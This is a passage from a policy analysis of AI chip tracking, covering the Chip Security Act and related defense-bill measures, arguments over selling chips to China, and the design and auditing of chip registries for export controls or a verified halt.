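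The Chip Security Act is Congress's main attempt to track chips after that first sale. It would apply to AI chips that already need export licences and to computers that contain them. Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, it has no minimum cluster size, so it would cover even a single exported chip. It would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

Its main requirement is a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this doesn't have to be part of the chip. A revised draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gives several options:

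- An inspector could visit the approved site periodically and check the inventory.
- An American company that keeps secure control of the chips, or one of its subsidiaries, could certify that none are missing.
- A trusted server could use ping-based location verification, which limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply.
- The Commerce Department could accept another method if it verified location with "significant confidence".

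The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later text in March 2026, parts of which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That text calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, which is a narrower goal than knowing where every chip is. A system that could prove a chip was outside China would meet this goal even if it couldn't tell one Malaysian data center from another.

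The committee's text also limits the duty to what is practicable with techniques available on the day the Act becomes law. Because the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, much of the Act's effect depends on how demanding its officials are.

Most of the other detail comes from the July 2025 draft:

| Measure | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported AI chips | Commerce Department | One year after the Act becomes law |
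| Make licence holders report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce Department | One year after the Act becomes law |
| Study better mechanisms and report to Congress | Commerce Department | One year after the Act becomes law |
| Require any better mechanisms that the study supports | Commerce Department | Two years after the study |
| Keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user | Commerce Department, if it chooses | None |

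Under the reporting duty, licence holders would have to report a chip found in the wrong country, a chip that had gone to a different user, and any attempt to disable or deceive the tracking. These reports could help investigators even when the location data was false, because a manufacturer or distributor may notice strange behaviour before the government does.

The optional record in the last row would amount to a registry of exported chips. The department could require licence holders to supply the information, and could verify ownership and location itself. But the draft only says the department "may" do this, so a future administration could run a detailed registry or none at all.

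The study is narrower than first planned. The original bill required the department to examine ways of verifying workloads, meaning the computations that chips perform, and ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function. The numbering in the July draft suggests that its drafters cut both items, though a general clause lets the department examine any other method it considers appropriate. Neither item is essential for catching smugglers. Workload verification would matter much more to an agreement that restricted training.

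The draft also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or hardware-based location checks. As written, officials would learn from the system that someone had diverted a chip, but the system would not disable it. Officials would still have to investigate, stop further sales to the people involved and bring charges.

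Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out two weaknesses that seem real. Inspections only have to be "periodic", so a dishonest owner might know when inspectors were coming and borrow enough chips to pass. The deadlines are also long. The first draft gave the department 180 days to introduce the security mechanism, and the later drafts give it a year.

If the Act became law this month, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and any stronger ones might not be required until December 2029. Chips exported before the first deadline would remain outside the system. If compute abroad grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, the estimated worldwide rate, those chips would make up nearly 40% of that compute a year after the deadline, though their share would then shrink quickly.

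### The bill's route into the defense package

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives from both parties, including Democrat Bill Foster, a former physicist, introduced a House version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control bills to the package: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

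Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying he first signalled his support on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and cites a Bloomberg report that the leaders could release the package within days. Congress had not passed it as of December 4.

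Congress could still change or drop the bills before a final vote. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill. This time the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committee chair have agreed to the bills, so the bills' chances look much better.

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales that the government might otherwise approve. Senator Jim Banks, its Republican sponsor, got it into the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). As Faisal describes it, the Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Act also targets Chinese companies' remote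 use of chips in foreign data centers.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban. Equipment controls support chip tracking by limiting China's production of its own chips, which no American tracking system would cover because they never pass through an American exporter.

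The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is a fourth bill, separate from the three that Scott endorsed. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. It would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that their information helped the government collect. This could be a cheap addition to technical tracking, because employees of a front company or a data center often know where the chips went. It would also work for older chips that can't report their location.

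### Denying chips or selling them with tracking

People who want to deny China chips argue that every advanced chip there, whether smuggled or sold under a government license, adds to a rival's capabilities. At the hearing Scott said that if chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut". Warren supports all three bills in the defense package.

In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang agrees that the United States must win the global competition in AI, but he thinks it does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also thinks American buyers should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than any other country. On this view, foreign sales support the American lead by making other countries dependent on American suppliers and keeping customers away from Chinese ones.

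The Trump administration acted on something like this view in December 2025, when it allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, and a rule the following month set the conditions. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy, less than a tenth of the number of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal, and has told investors not to expect revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would not by itself ban the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, but Congress could use the act's 30-day window to block individual licences.

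The H200 episode doesn't clearly support either side. Legal sales may reduce smuggling, and Epoch AI found signs that black-market demand fell when the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025. But legal sales also depend on Beijing allowing the imports, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

Chip companies have also argued that compulsory tracking would harm American sales, mainly because foreign customers may not trust hardware that reports to a server under American influence. In July 2025, for example, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to avoid harming the AI chip industry through the defense bill.

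The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act addresses these concerns. Besides its language on kill switches, it would have the Commerce Department assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are. If foreign chips were plentiful enough to undermine the Act, the department could first try to bring them under American rules and, if that failed, waive the Act's requirements.

The industry's argument is weaker while China has trouble producing enough chips. A data center owner in Malaysia who dislikes American tracking has few other places to buy large numbers of advanced chips. That could change if Chinese production grows, and a hardware mandate would be hard to reverse by then. Requirements that a company can meet with software or inspections carry less of this risk.

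Nvidia's behaviour also suggests that tracking is less harmful to business than the industry has claimed. According to a Newsroom America summary, MIT Technology Review reported that the company had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia presents it as a way to fight smuggling. Three days after the announcement, Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

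A company's own programme is still a poor substitute for a legal duty. Nvidia profits from the sales it would be checking, and its statements about Megaspeed's missing chips have not settled the matter. Nvidia could also drop the requirement once political attention moved elsewhere. A law could make other chip companies follow the same rules, so buyers couldn't avoid tracking by changing supplier.

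The July 2025 draft presents tracking both as a way to catch smugglers and as a reason to relax other controls. Chips with better security would get licences faster, and trusted partners could receive larger shipments. This could work well for a country such as Malaysia, where the main objection to selling it more chips is that they might end up in China.

Chip tracking does much less to settle the argument about selling to China itself. An H200 that Nvidia sells legally to a company in Beijing would be in its declared location, with its declared owner, and would pass every check in the Chip Security Act. It would also add to China's compute, which supporters of denying China chips want to prevent.

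## Why opposed plans ask for the same measures

A halt and a lasting American lead are incompatible goals. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the US lead in AI, which export controls exist to protect. Yet people in both camps want the US government to track AI chips, check where they are and find out who rents them. Both plans have to constrain people who may not cooperate, and chips are easier to withhold than anything else AI development needs.

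### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people. It rates compute highly on four properties: governments can detect it, withhold it and count it, and few companies make it. It rates none of the other inputs highly on any of the four.

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A coalition enforcing a halt could search satellite images for secret training sites of this size, and US officials could use the same images to estimate how much compute China has.

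This property helps the American plan more, because it weakens as clusters get smaller. At the same rate, 16 H100s (the limit for undeclared clusters in MIRI's draft) would draw about 20 kilowatts, less than many electric-car fast chargers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some data centers may be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and that finding one doesn't reveal which models it runs.

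Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out. Algorithms are much harder to withhold once someone has published them. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Export controls use compute's excludability to restrict selected countries and companies, whereas a halt would use it to restrict everyone, including the coalition's own AI companies.

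Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, so they can write a limit into a treaty or licence and check whether someone has exceeded it. They can use the same figures to measure one country's lead over another. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%, a lead of five to one. Skill is much harder to compare. Sastry and colleagues point out that even citation counts, a common measure of scientists' output, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

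The last property is a concentrated supply chain. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center graphics chips, and ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with nuclear technology. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

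Both a halt and a US lead depend on chips being made in only a few factories. For a halt, this matters because there are fewer sites to inspect. If China built many more factories, a halt could still work as long as China let inspectors in. The American plan also needs the factories to be in friendly countries, so it would be much less effective if Chinese production caught up.

Sastry and colleagues then list policies that these properties make possible, including an international chip registry, a joint AI project between countries, and ways to change the overall pace of AI progress or shift AI development from one country to another. The paper has 19 authors, who disagree about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable. It is more a list of tools than a plan, which helps explain why people with opposed aims can draw on it.

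### Proposals that openly serve both aims

Some proposals say explicitly that the same tools could help either to halt AI development or to win the AI race. MIRI's draft agreement has an appendix of steps that could begin now, before any treaty. There, Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips and study smuggling routes, and that the US government set up an interagency group on location verification. They also recommend overseeing chip use through cloud companies, making export controls flexible enough to keep up with new technology, and keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries.

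A supporter of an American lead could agree to all of this. But the same appendix recommends hotlines between US and Chinese officials, sharing the locations of large data centers with other countries, and not building secret ones. These steps are much harder to reconcile with a race, and they are the ones that would give China some assurance about what the United States was doing.

Arguing from the other side, Avellar and Grunewald call export controls indispensable for American influence over frontier AI, and their paper is mainly a guide to enforcing them. They add that enforcing the controls is also a chance to test methods that could later support broader AI agreements.

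That seems right, but such a test would leave out the hardest case, which is a government hiding a project on its own territory, where it would control the site, the police and the records. Avellar and Grunewald rated their methods against state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers, but not against such a government.

Belfield describes in more detail how one system could turn into the other. The United States and its allies would first register advanced chips to stop diversion. Later, the same controls could support a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that they followed its safety rules for frontier AI. Belfield would also offer access to chips as an incentive to join a US-led project in which allied governments and companies build frontier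 AI together.

Belfield argues that export controls are the place to start because Washington will probably strengthen them anyway, and doing so "preserves the option" of using them for safety later. Belfield accepts that China could see the arrangement as hostile, but replies that an agreement would at least let it regain access to chips by meeting the conditions. But nothing obliges the United States to use the controls for safety, and a government that had built the system to stay ahead might prefer to keep using it for that purpose.

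The Center for AI Safety says little about safety in its case for the Chip Security Act. In 2023 the organisation published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from its advocacy arm, argues that "AI Chips Decide the AI Race". It claims that China depends on the West for more than 90% of its AI compute, and that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms.

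This may simply be the argument most likely to persuade Congress. Some politicians also seem to hold both views sincerely. Senator Warren wants to rein in AI development and, according to Faisal, thinks that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

### Chip tracking in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects both a voluntary halt and an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The paper instead proposes deterrence between the great powers, efforts to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states), and economic and military competition.

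Hendrycks and colleagues call the deterrence part of their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert hacking and, in the extreme, bomb data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, and that governments that understood it would not race for a monopoly.

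Chip security supports deterrence. Threats of sabotage may not restrain a terrorist group, so the great powers have to prevent it from getting chips. Inspections would also help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers, which would make an unnecessary attack less likely.

Chips also matter for competition. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to do much of the work of skilled people, so a country with more chips would in effect have a larger workforce. They want the United States to make more of its own chips, partly because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off supply. Although they present chip tracking as protection against rogue actors, their example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. Catching that facility would also protect the American lead.

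The proposed controls are stricter than those in the Chip Security Act. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and even trusted companies would have to report every resale or move. Cameras would monitor declared chips, and officials would confirm the disposal of old ones. Chips could also disable themselves if they crossed a forbidden border or their authorisation lapsed.

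Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a treaty to halt AI as "toothless", partly on the grounds that there is no way to verify it. Yet the cameras, inventories and inspections they propose are among the tools that MIRI would use for verification. If these measures worked as well as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, this objection to a halt would be much weaker. Better tracking would not address their other main objection, that militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid.

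They also claim too confidently that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. The test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite suggests that this is true only of large ones.

A larger gap is that deterrence has to work in both directions, and export licences would not help Beijing learn about chips in Texas as they would help Washington learn about chips in Malaysia. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest encouraging China to track its own chips, much as the United States helped to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. This could keep chips away from terrorists, but two national registers would not reassure either government about the other unless each could check the other's entries.

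### Does agreement show that the measures are sound?

Support from people with opposed aims is some evidence that a measure is good, since neither side gains from a system that can't find chips. But the two sides did not reach their conclusions independently. Much of the agreement comes from a small group of researchers who read and cite each other. Belfield and Heim were both main authors of the paper by Sastry and colleagues. Heim also led the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Scher and colleagues cite for cloud oversight and Avellar and Grunewald cite for adding up a customer's compute.

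Political support can also grow for reasons unrelated to whether tracking works. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates expected the allegations to make new chip laws more likely.

Statements that chip tracking is feasible are better evidence when they come from people with a reason to oppose it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's own representatives reportedly told Representative Foster in private that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Still, a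 company that wanted to avoid the requirements had reason to call them impossible. If Foster's account is accurate, it is good evidence that location checks are feasible, though not that anyone could verify a halt.

The agreement looks weakest on who would control the data. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, answers privacy concerns by stressing that companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that the Act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". Both assurances make the Act easier to accept in Washington, but under a halt, foreign inspectors would have to see the records even when nobody suspected a violation, and they would have to know what the chips were computing.

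(The same document claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the Act merely does not require them.)

Other proposals also give the data to parties their supporters trust. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a registry run by BIS, and Belfield's would start with the United States and its allies. MIRI's register would belong to an international body that the United States and China oversee together. A good test of the convergence is whether supporters would still want a registry that their rival could read. MIRI's plan passes this test because it depends on mutual access. The American bills don't give China access to data on American chips, and Congress seems very unlikely to add it.

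China does not share in the agreement. The American system would restrict Chinese access to chips, and Chow reported in July 2026 that Beijing had denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains.

The agreement between these plans is fairly good evidence that governments can trace AI chips, especially new ones, but weak evidence that one system would satisfy both sides. Much of the support depends on each side expecting to trust whoever runs the system.

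### What each aim demands

The two aims also differ in how quickly violations must be found. Smuggled chips add to China's compute over several years, so finding them after two months is still useful if it stops the next shipment. Under a halt, a hidden cluster could finish a banned training run within days. Speed may matter more for export controls than this suggests, however. Rehman expects very advanced AI to arrive before some of the Chip Security Act's deadlines.

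False alarms would also be more dangerous under a halt. If BIS wrongly suspects diversion, a company may lose sales while it proves its innocence. Under MIRI's draft, credible evidence of a secret superintelligence project could justify a cyberattack or a military strike, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Officials enforcing a halt would therefore need stronger evidence than export officials do, and would have less time to gather it.

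| Requirement | Verified halt | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Existing and new AI chips in every member country, including the United States | Controlled AI chips outside the United States, mainly new exports |
| Smallest cluster | Just above 16 H100-equivalents | One exported chip in law, though small losses barely affect the lead |
| Who holds the data | An international body, with access for both the United States and China | Exporters, chip owners or auditors, who report to BIS |
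| Expected cheater | A government with a secret project, or a country outside the agreement | Shell companies, smuggling brokers and state-linked buyers |
| Speed of detection | About a day for 10,000 H100s, and 12 days for 1,000 | Weeks or months, if that is soon enough to stop further shipments |
| Response | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or destruction of hardware | Fines, prosecution and refusal of further exports |

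## Building and auditing a chip registry

A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they should be. BIS doesn't have one, and CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) treats this as a main obstacle to enforcement.

BIS already receives some of the data a registry could use: electronic export filings, quarterly reports from fabricators, and twice-yearly inventory reports from the data centers it has pre-approved. Avellar and Grunewald point out that only the inventory reports show which chips are on site now.

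### Deciding which chips count

The easiest way to define which chips a registry covers is to adopt the definition in US export controls, which exporters already apply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this definition for agreements between rival states. However, chipmakers can design chips that fall just below a fixed threshold, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20.

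*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit that would keep a register of AI chips, would instead cover any chip that could feasibly do a significant part of training a high-risk model. Companies would find this rule harder to design around, but they would also argue with officials about particular chips. There is a good reason to include a chip in doubtful cases, because staff can delete an entry later but may never trace chips sold without one.

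A broad definition of the chips to be registered would include some gaming cards. *OHGOOD* proposes to stop tracking a card once a shop sells it to a low-risk buyer, keeping only something like the order number. Auditors would check shops that removed many cards from tracking this way, and an AI company that later bought up such cards would have to register them again.

*OHGOOD* would also drop chips from the register as they became obsolete. This would do little harm to an American lead, because old chips add little to China's total computing power, but it would be a mistake under a halt, because an old H100 performs as many operations as it did when new.

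### Giving each chip an identity

Most manufacturers already give their AI chips serial numbers, which are enough to start a registry, but a serial number on a sticker is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they prefer a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. An inspector would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with its key. The inspector would then check the signature against the registry, and a replica with the right sticker would fail this check.

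The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a capable state that had the chip. They think chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop. *OHGOOD* puts the price of a separate security chip at under a dollar, compared with $40,000 or more for an AI chip. But the key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, or someone could cheat by moving it to another processor.

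A registry could begin with serial numbers and add keys as new hardware arrived. Export officials could manage with weak identifiers for a while, because most smugglers can't extract a key from a chip, but a halt would need stronger identifiers much sooner.

### Recording manufacture and first sale

Either makers or owners could report chips to the register, but makers are much easier to supervise. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, found that two or three American vendors would be enough, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market. That figure leaves out companies such as Google that mostly kept their chips and rented them out. Belfield's minimum list of six companies is better: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would still miss Chinese-made chips.

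Makers don't know where a chip goes after its first sale. Its current owner does, but may have a reason to lie. It is therefore best to collect reports from both, so that an auditor can compare them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two linked records. Factories would report their production volumes, specifications and sales to the first, and the second would track each finished chip from owner to owner.

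### Logging transfers, owners and locations

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft text for a BIS rule, adapted from an existing duty to report exports of thermal imaging cameras. For each item that changes hands or moves to a new address, the previous owner would send BIS:

- the serial number, or a more tamper-resistant identifier if the device has one
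- the product name and export control classification
- whether the owner has declared the item lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner
- the same details for whoever owns or runs the new location
- the expected start and end dates of the transfer
- a purchase order, if there is one

The rule would apply only to transfers involving a foreign place or company and more than 100 items in three months. The items in this export class are computers and boards containing controlled chips, so an owner could move 100 servers with eight H100s each without reporting them. Those 800 chips would hardly affect China's total, but at the speeds MIRI assumes, a training run on them could break MIRI's training ban in about 15 days.

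Under the draft rule, only the seller reports a transfer. *OHGOOD* would have the buyer confirm it too, since a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips that it had kept or smuggled. It would also require both companies to prove their identity and name their true owners when they open an account. These changes would clearly improve the draft rule and cost little.

It is less clear whether BIS could make two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. Convergence Analysis thinks this would need a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rule and would alarm US allies. CNAS thinks BIS already has the powers and budget to introduce the rule CNAS proposes. CNAS has the better legal argument, because US export law already applies to resale abroad, but the allies might still object. If a company refused to report, BIS could punish it by putting it on the Entity List and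 advising Nvidia to stop supplying it.

A registry can also list clusters instead of individual chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers using more than a megawatt, or roughly 1,000 H100s, might have to register. A cluster registry is cheaper and shows who has enough connected chips for a large training run, while a chip registry shows which chips have gone missing and who had them last. Chip records alone could be enough for export enforcement, but a halt would require both. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining technical location checks with a central registry.

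CNAS's draft doesn't count a lease as a change of ownership, so the record wouldn't show who was renting the chips. *OHGOOD* would have cloud companies report rentals within seven days, with less detail for low-risk customers.

### Recording destruction

An owner who wants to hide chips can report them as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, owners of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would replace 90,000 a year, as many as nine secret clusters of 10,000 would hold.

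*OHGOOD* proposes accepting owners' reports of destruction, loss and theft but investigating large ones. It says there would probably be few such reports, because companies usually sell old chips instead of scrapping them. This approach should be enough for export enforcement, but for a halt, an official would need to check the chip's identity and watch its destruction. British government standards for destroying sensitive memory already specify methods such as shredding and smelting. Collecting dead chips at a few sites would make this easier than sending officials to every data center.

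### Who holds the register

BIS could start a registry soonest, and American companies already report to it. But it would have little reason to list chips in the United States, and China would have no grounds to trust its figures. An international body would solve the trust problem if both countries could inspect its records, though it could take years to set up.

A chip agreement could borrow a compromise from nuclear safeguards. Member states keep their own accounts of nuclear material and share the data with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which audits them. Under a similar arrangement for chips, BIS could keep its database but would have to open it to auditors.

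*OHGOOD* would go further and make the whole register public by default. This would let outside researchers look for errors, but it could help thieves follow valuable shipments. A government might also see how far behind it was and buy more chips. *OHGOOD* accepts that precise locations may have to stay confidential, which seems unavoidable for military sites.

### Three registries compared

CNAS describes a registry that BIS could build within about a year, as do Avellar and Grunewald. Belfield's registry would be the first step in the Secure Chips Agreement, a proposed non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart's registry is for a possible agreement between the United States and China.

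| | Registry BIS could build | Secure Chips Agreement | Ownership and location registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported chips under US controls | State-of-the-art chips, from factory to destruction | AI chips in all participating countries, including existing ones |
| Who reports | Owner before each transfer | Makers, sellers and resellers | Chip owners and data center operators |
| Identity | Serial number at first | Unique digital or physical ID | Private key or similar |
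| Holder | BIS | The United States and its allies | A central regulator |
| Main check | Random return requests | Random audits, with the last recorded holder responsible for missing chips | Inspections, cameras and power readings |

Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up their registry in less than a year, since it needs no new technology. But they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks. The BIS version doesn't need that level of political will, and CNAS estimated that a BIS pilot would cost less than $1 million.

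Belfield's registry falls between the other two. It would track chips throughout their lifespan, which a halt requires, but the countries running it would all be on one side.

### Matching production with declared stock

The first audit is a piece of arithmetic that auditors can do for a company, a country or the world:

expected stock = last count + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed

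Suppose owners in one country declared 400,000 chips in January. By July, sellers report sending 150,000 more there, owners have shipped 30,000 abroad, and officials have certified that 2,000 were destroyed. The country should have 518,000 chips. If its owners declare only 500,000, 18,000 are unaccounted for. Cluster totals are enough to reveal this shortfall, but auditors need serial numbers to identify the 18,000 chips and question the last owner of each.

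Al Ramiah and colleagues would have inspectors compare the register with factory output, customs documents and the purchase records of large users. Some of the dies on a wafer are defective, so inspectors would also need to count the scrap. Otherwise, a factory could report good dies as waste.

Late reports can also create false gaps. CNAS's draft would give owners until the end of the following month to report a transfer, so one made on March 1 could go unreported until April 30. If compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, chips less than two months old make up about 15% of it. *OHGOOD*'s seven-day deadline would cut the share that could be unreported to about 2%. Auditors can also reduce false gaps by waiting for the late reports and then comparing figures as of the same date.

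Epoch AI's public data already allows a crude audit, but it leaves 22% of the world's AI chips without a known owner. Without better records, nobody can tell which of those chips are missing and which are in ordinary use.

Comparing totals won't reveal a false address. If a company declares 10,000 chips in Malaysia but has moved them to China, the totals still match, so someone has to check the chips directly.

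### Random return requests

BIS could check chips cheaply by asking owners to send some in. In the version that CNAS proposed in 2023 and Avellar and Grunewald have developed further, a check would work like this:

1. Every two weeks, BIS picks serial numbers at random from the registry and notifies the owners.
2. Each owner removes the chip and sends it by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline might be 24 to 48 hours, so that a chip in China couldn't arrive in time.
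3. Staff check the chip's identity, look for tampering and confirm where the parcel came from.
4. BIS returns the chip within a day or two, having lent the owner a spare if necessary.
5. If the chip is late, damaged or missing, BIS investigates. It can inspect the owner's buildings or temporarily bar the company from buying more.

The checks should add little burden because data centers already replace failed chips. CNAS proposed checking about one chip in 2,000 each year, a ninth of the number that would fail at the rate found in the supercomputer study.

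A returned chip shows that the owner still has access to it and that it was probably in the right country, but not which building it came from. That is usually enough for export controls. Under a halt, a government could pass this check by taking the chip out of a secret site and mailing it from the declared one, so inspectors would have to see chips where they are installed.

### How many chips to check

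Suppose a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* chips at random. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 random checks have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, that chance falls to 45%, and BIS would need about 300 checks to raise it to 95%. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of chips missing.

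CNAS turned the formula around to find the number of checks for a chosen confidence *p*, where *N* chips are missing from a stock of *S*:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

With 10,000 chips missing from a million and 90% confidence, the answer is 229. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year. If a registry listed all 20 million or so of the world's AI chips, 95% confidence would require:

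| Missing chips | Share of 20 million | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 60 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |
| 16 | 0.00008% | 3.4 million |

Random checks are therefore a cheap way to detect large-scale smuggling. At CNAS's 2023 prices, 6,000 checks twice a year would cost about $13 million, or 3% of the Trump administration's 2027 budget request for BIS. BIS could reduce the number of checks further by concentrating on risky buyers. If it suspected all 10,000 missing ones came from a million chips in Southeast Asia, 300 checks there would be enough.

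The same method has almost no chance of finding a cluster near MIRI's 16-chip threshold. It is also too slow for larger clusters, since 10,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in less time than the owner takes to pack the chip.

Even if 300 checks found no problems, nearly 1% of the chips could still be missing, which would be 200,000 worldwide. A single failure, though, may be only a typing error. If 0.5% of the entries were wrong for innocent reasons, 300 checks would turn up at least one of them 78% of the time. BIS would therefore have to measure the normal error rate first, perhaps at trusted cloud companies, and then look for owners with much higher rates.

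### How a registry fails

Chips sold before registration begins are the largest gap. CNAS's draft covers only exports after a starting date, so an older chip would stay off the register until its owner reported selling or moving it. Random checks can't find it, because inspectors choose which chips to check from the register. It would show up if it came in for repair and its serial number was in the maker's records but not on the register. Otherwise it would appear only as part of the difference between the maker's total sales and the registered stock.

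Chip makers could help by handing over past sales records, so that officials could ask each first buyer where the chips went. If total compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, unregistered older chips would make up at most 15% of it after two years and 6% after three. That share would be small enough for export controls, but officials enforcing a halt would still have to find the older chips.

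Resellers are the next weak point. CNAS argues that companies benefit under current law from knowing as little as possible about their customers, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. Belfield's rule that the last recorded holder is responsible would reverse this incentive, because a reseller would remain responsible for the chips until its buyer confirmed the sale. Warning signs would include unconfirmed sales, chips that stayed in a reseller's name for months, and groups of new companies that each bought just under the reporting threshold.

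*OHGOOD* also proposes a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% on each new chip, repaid to the current owner over five years. On a $40,000 chip, the repayments would be $400 a year. Smugglers would accept losing that much, but honest owners would have a reason to keep their entries up to date, and officials could start looking where payments went unclaimed.

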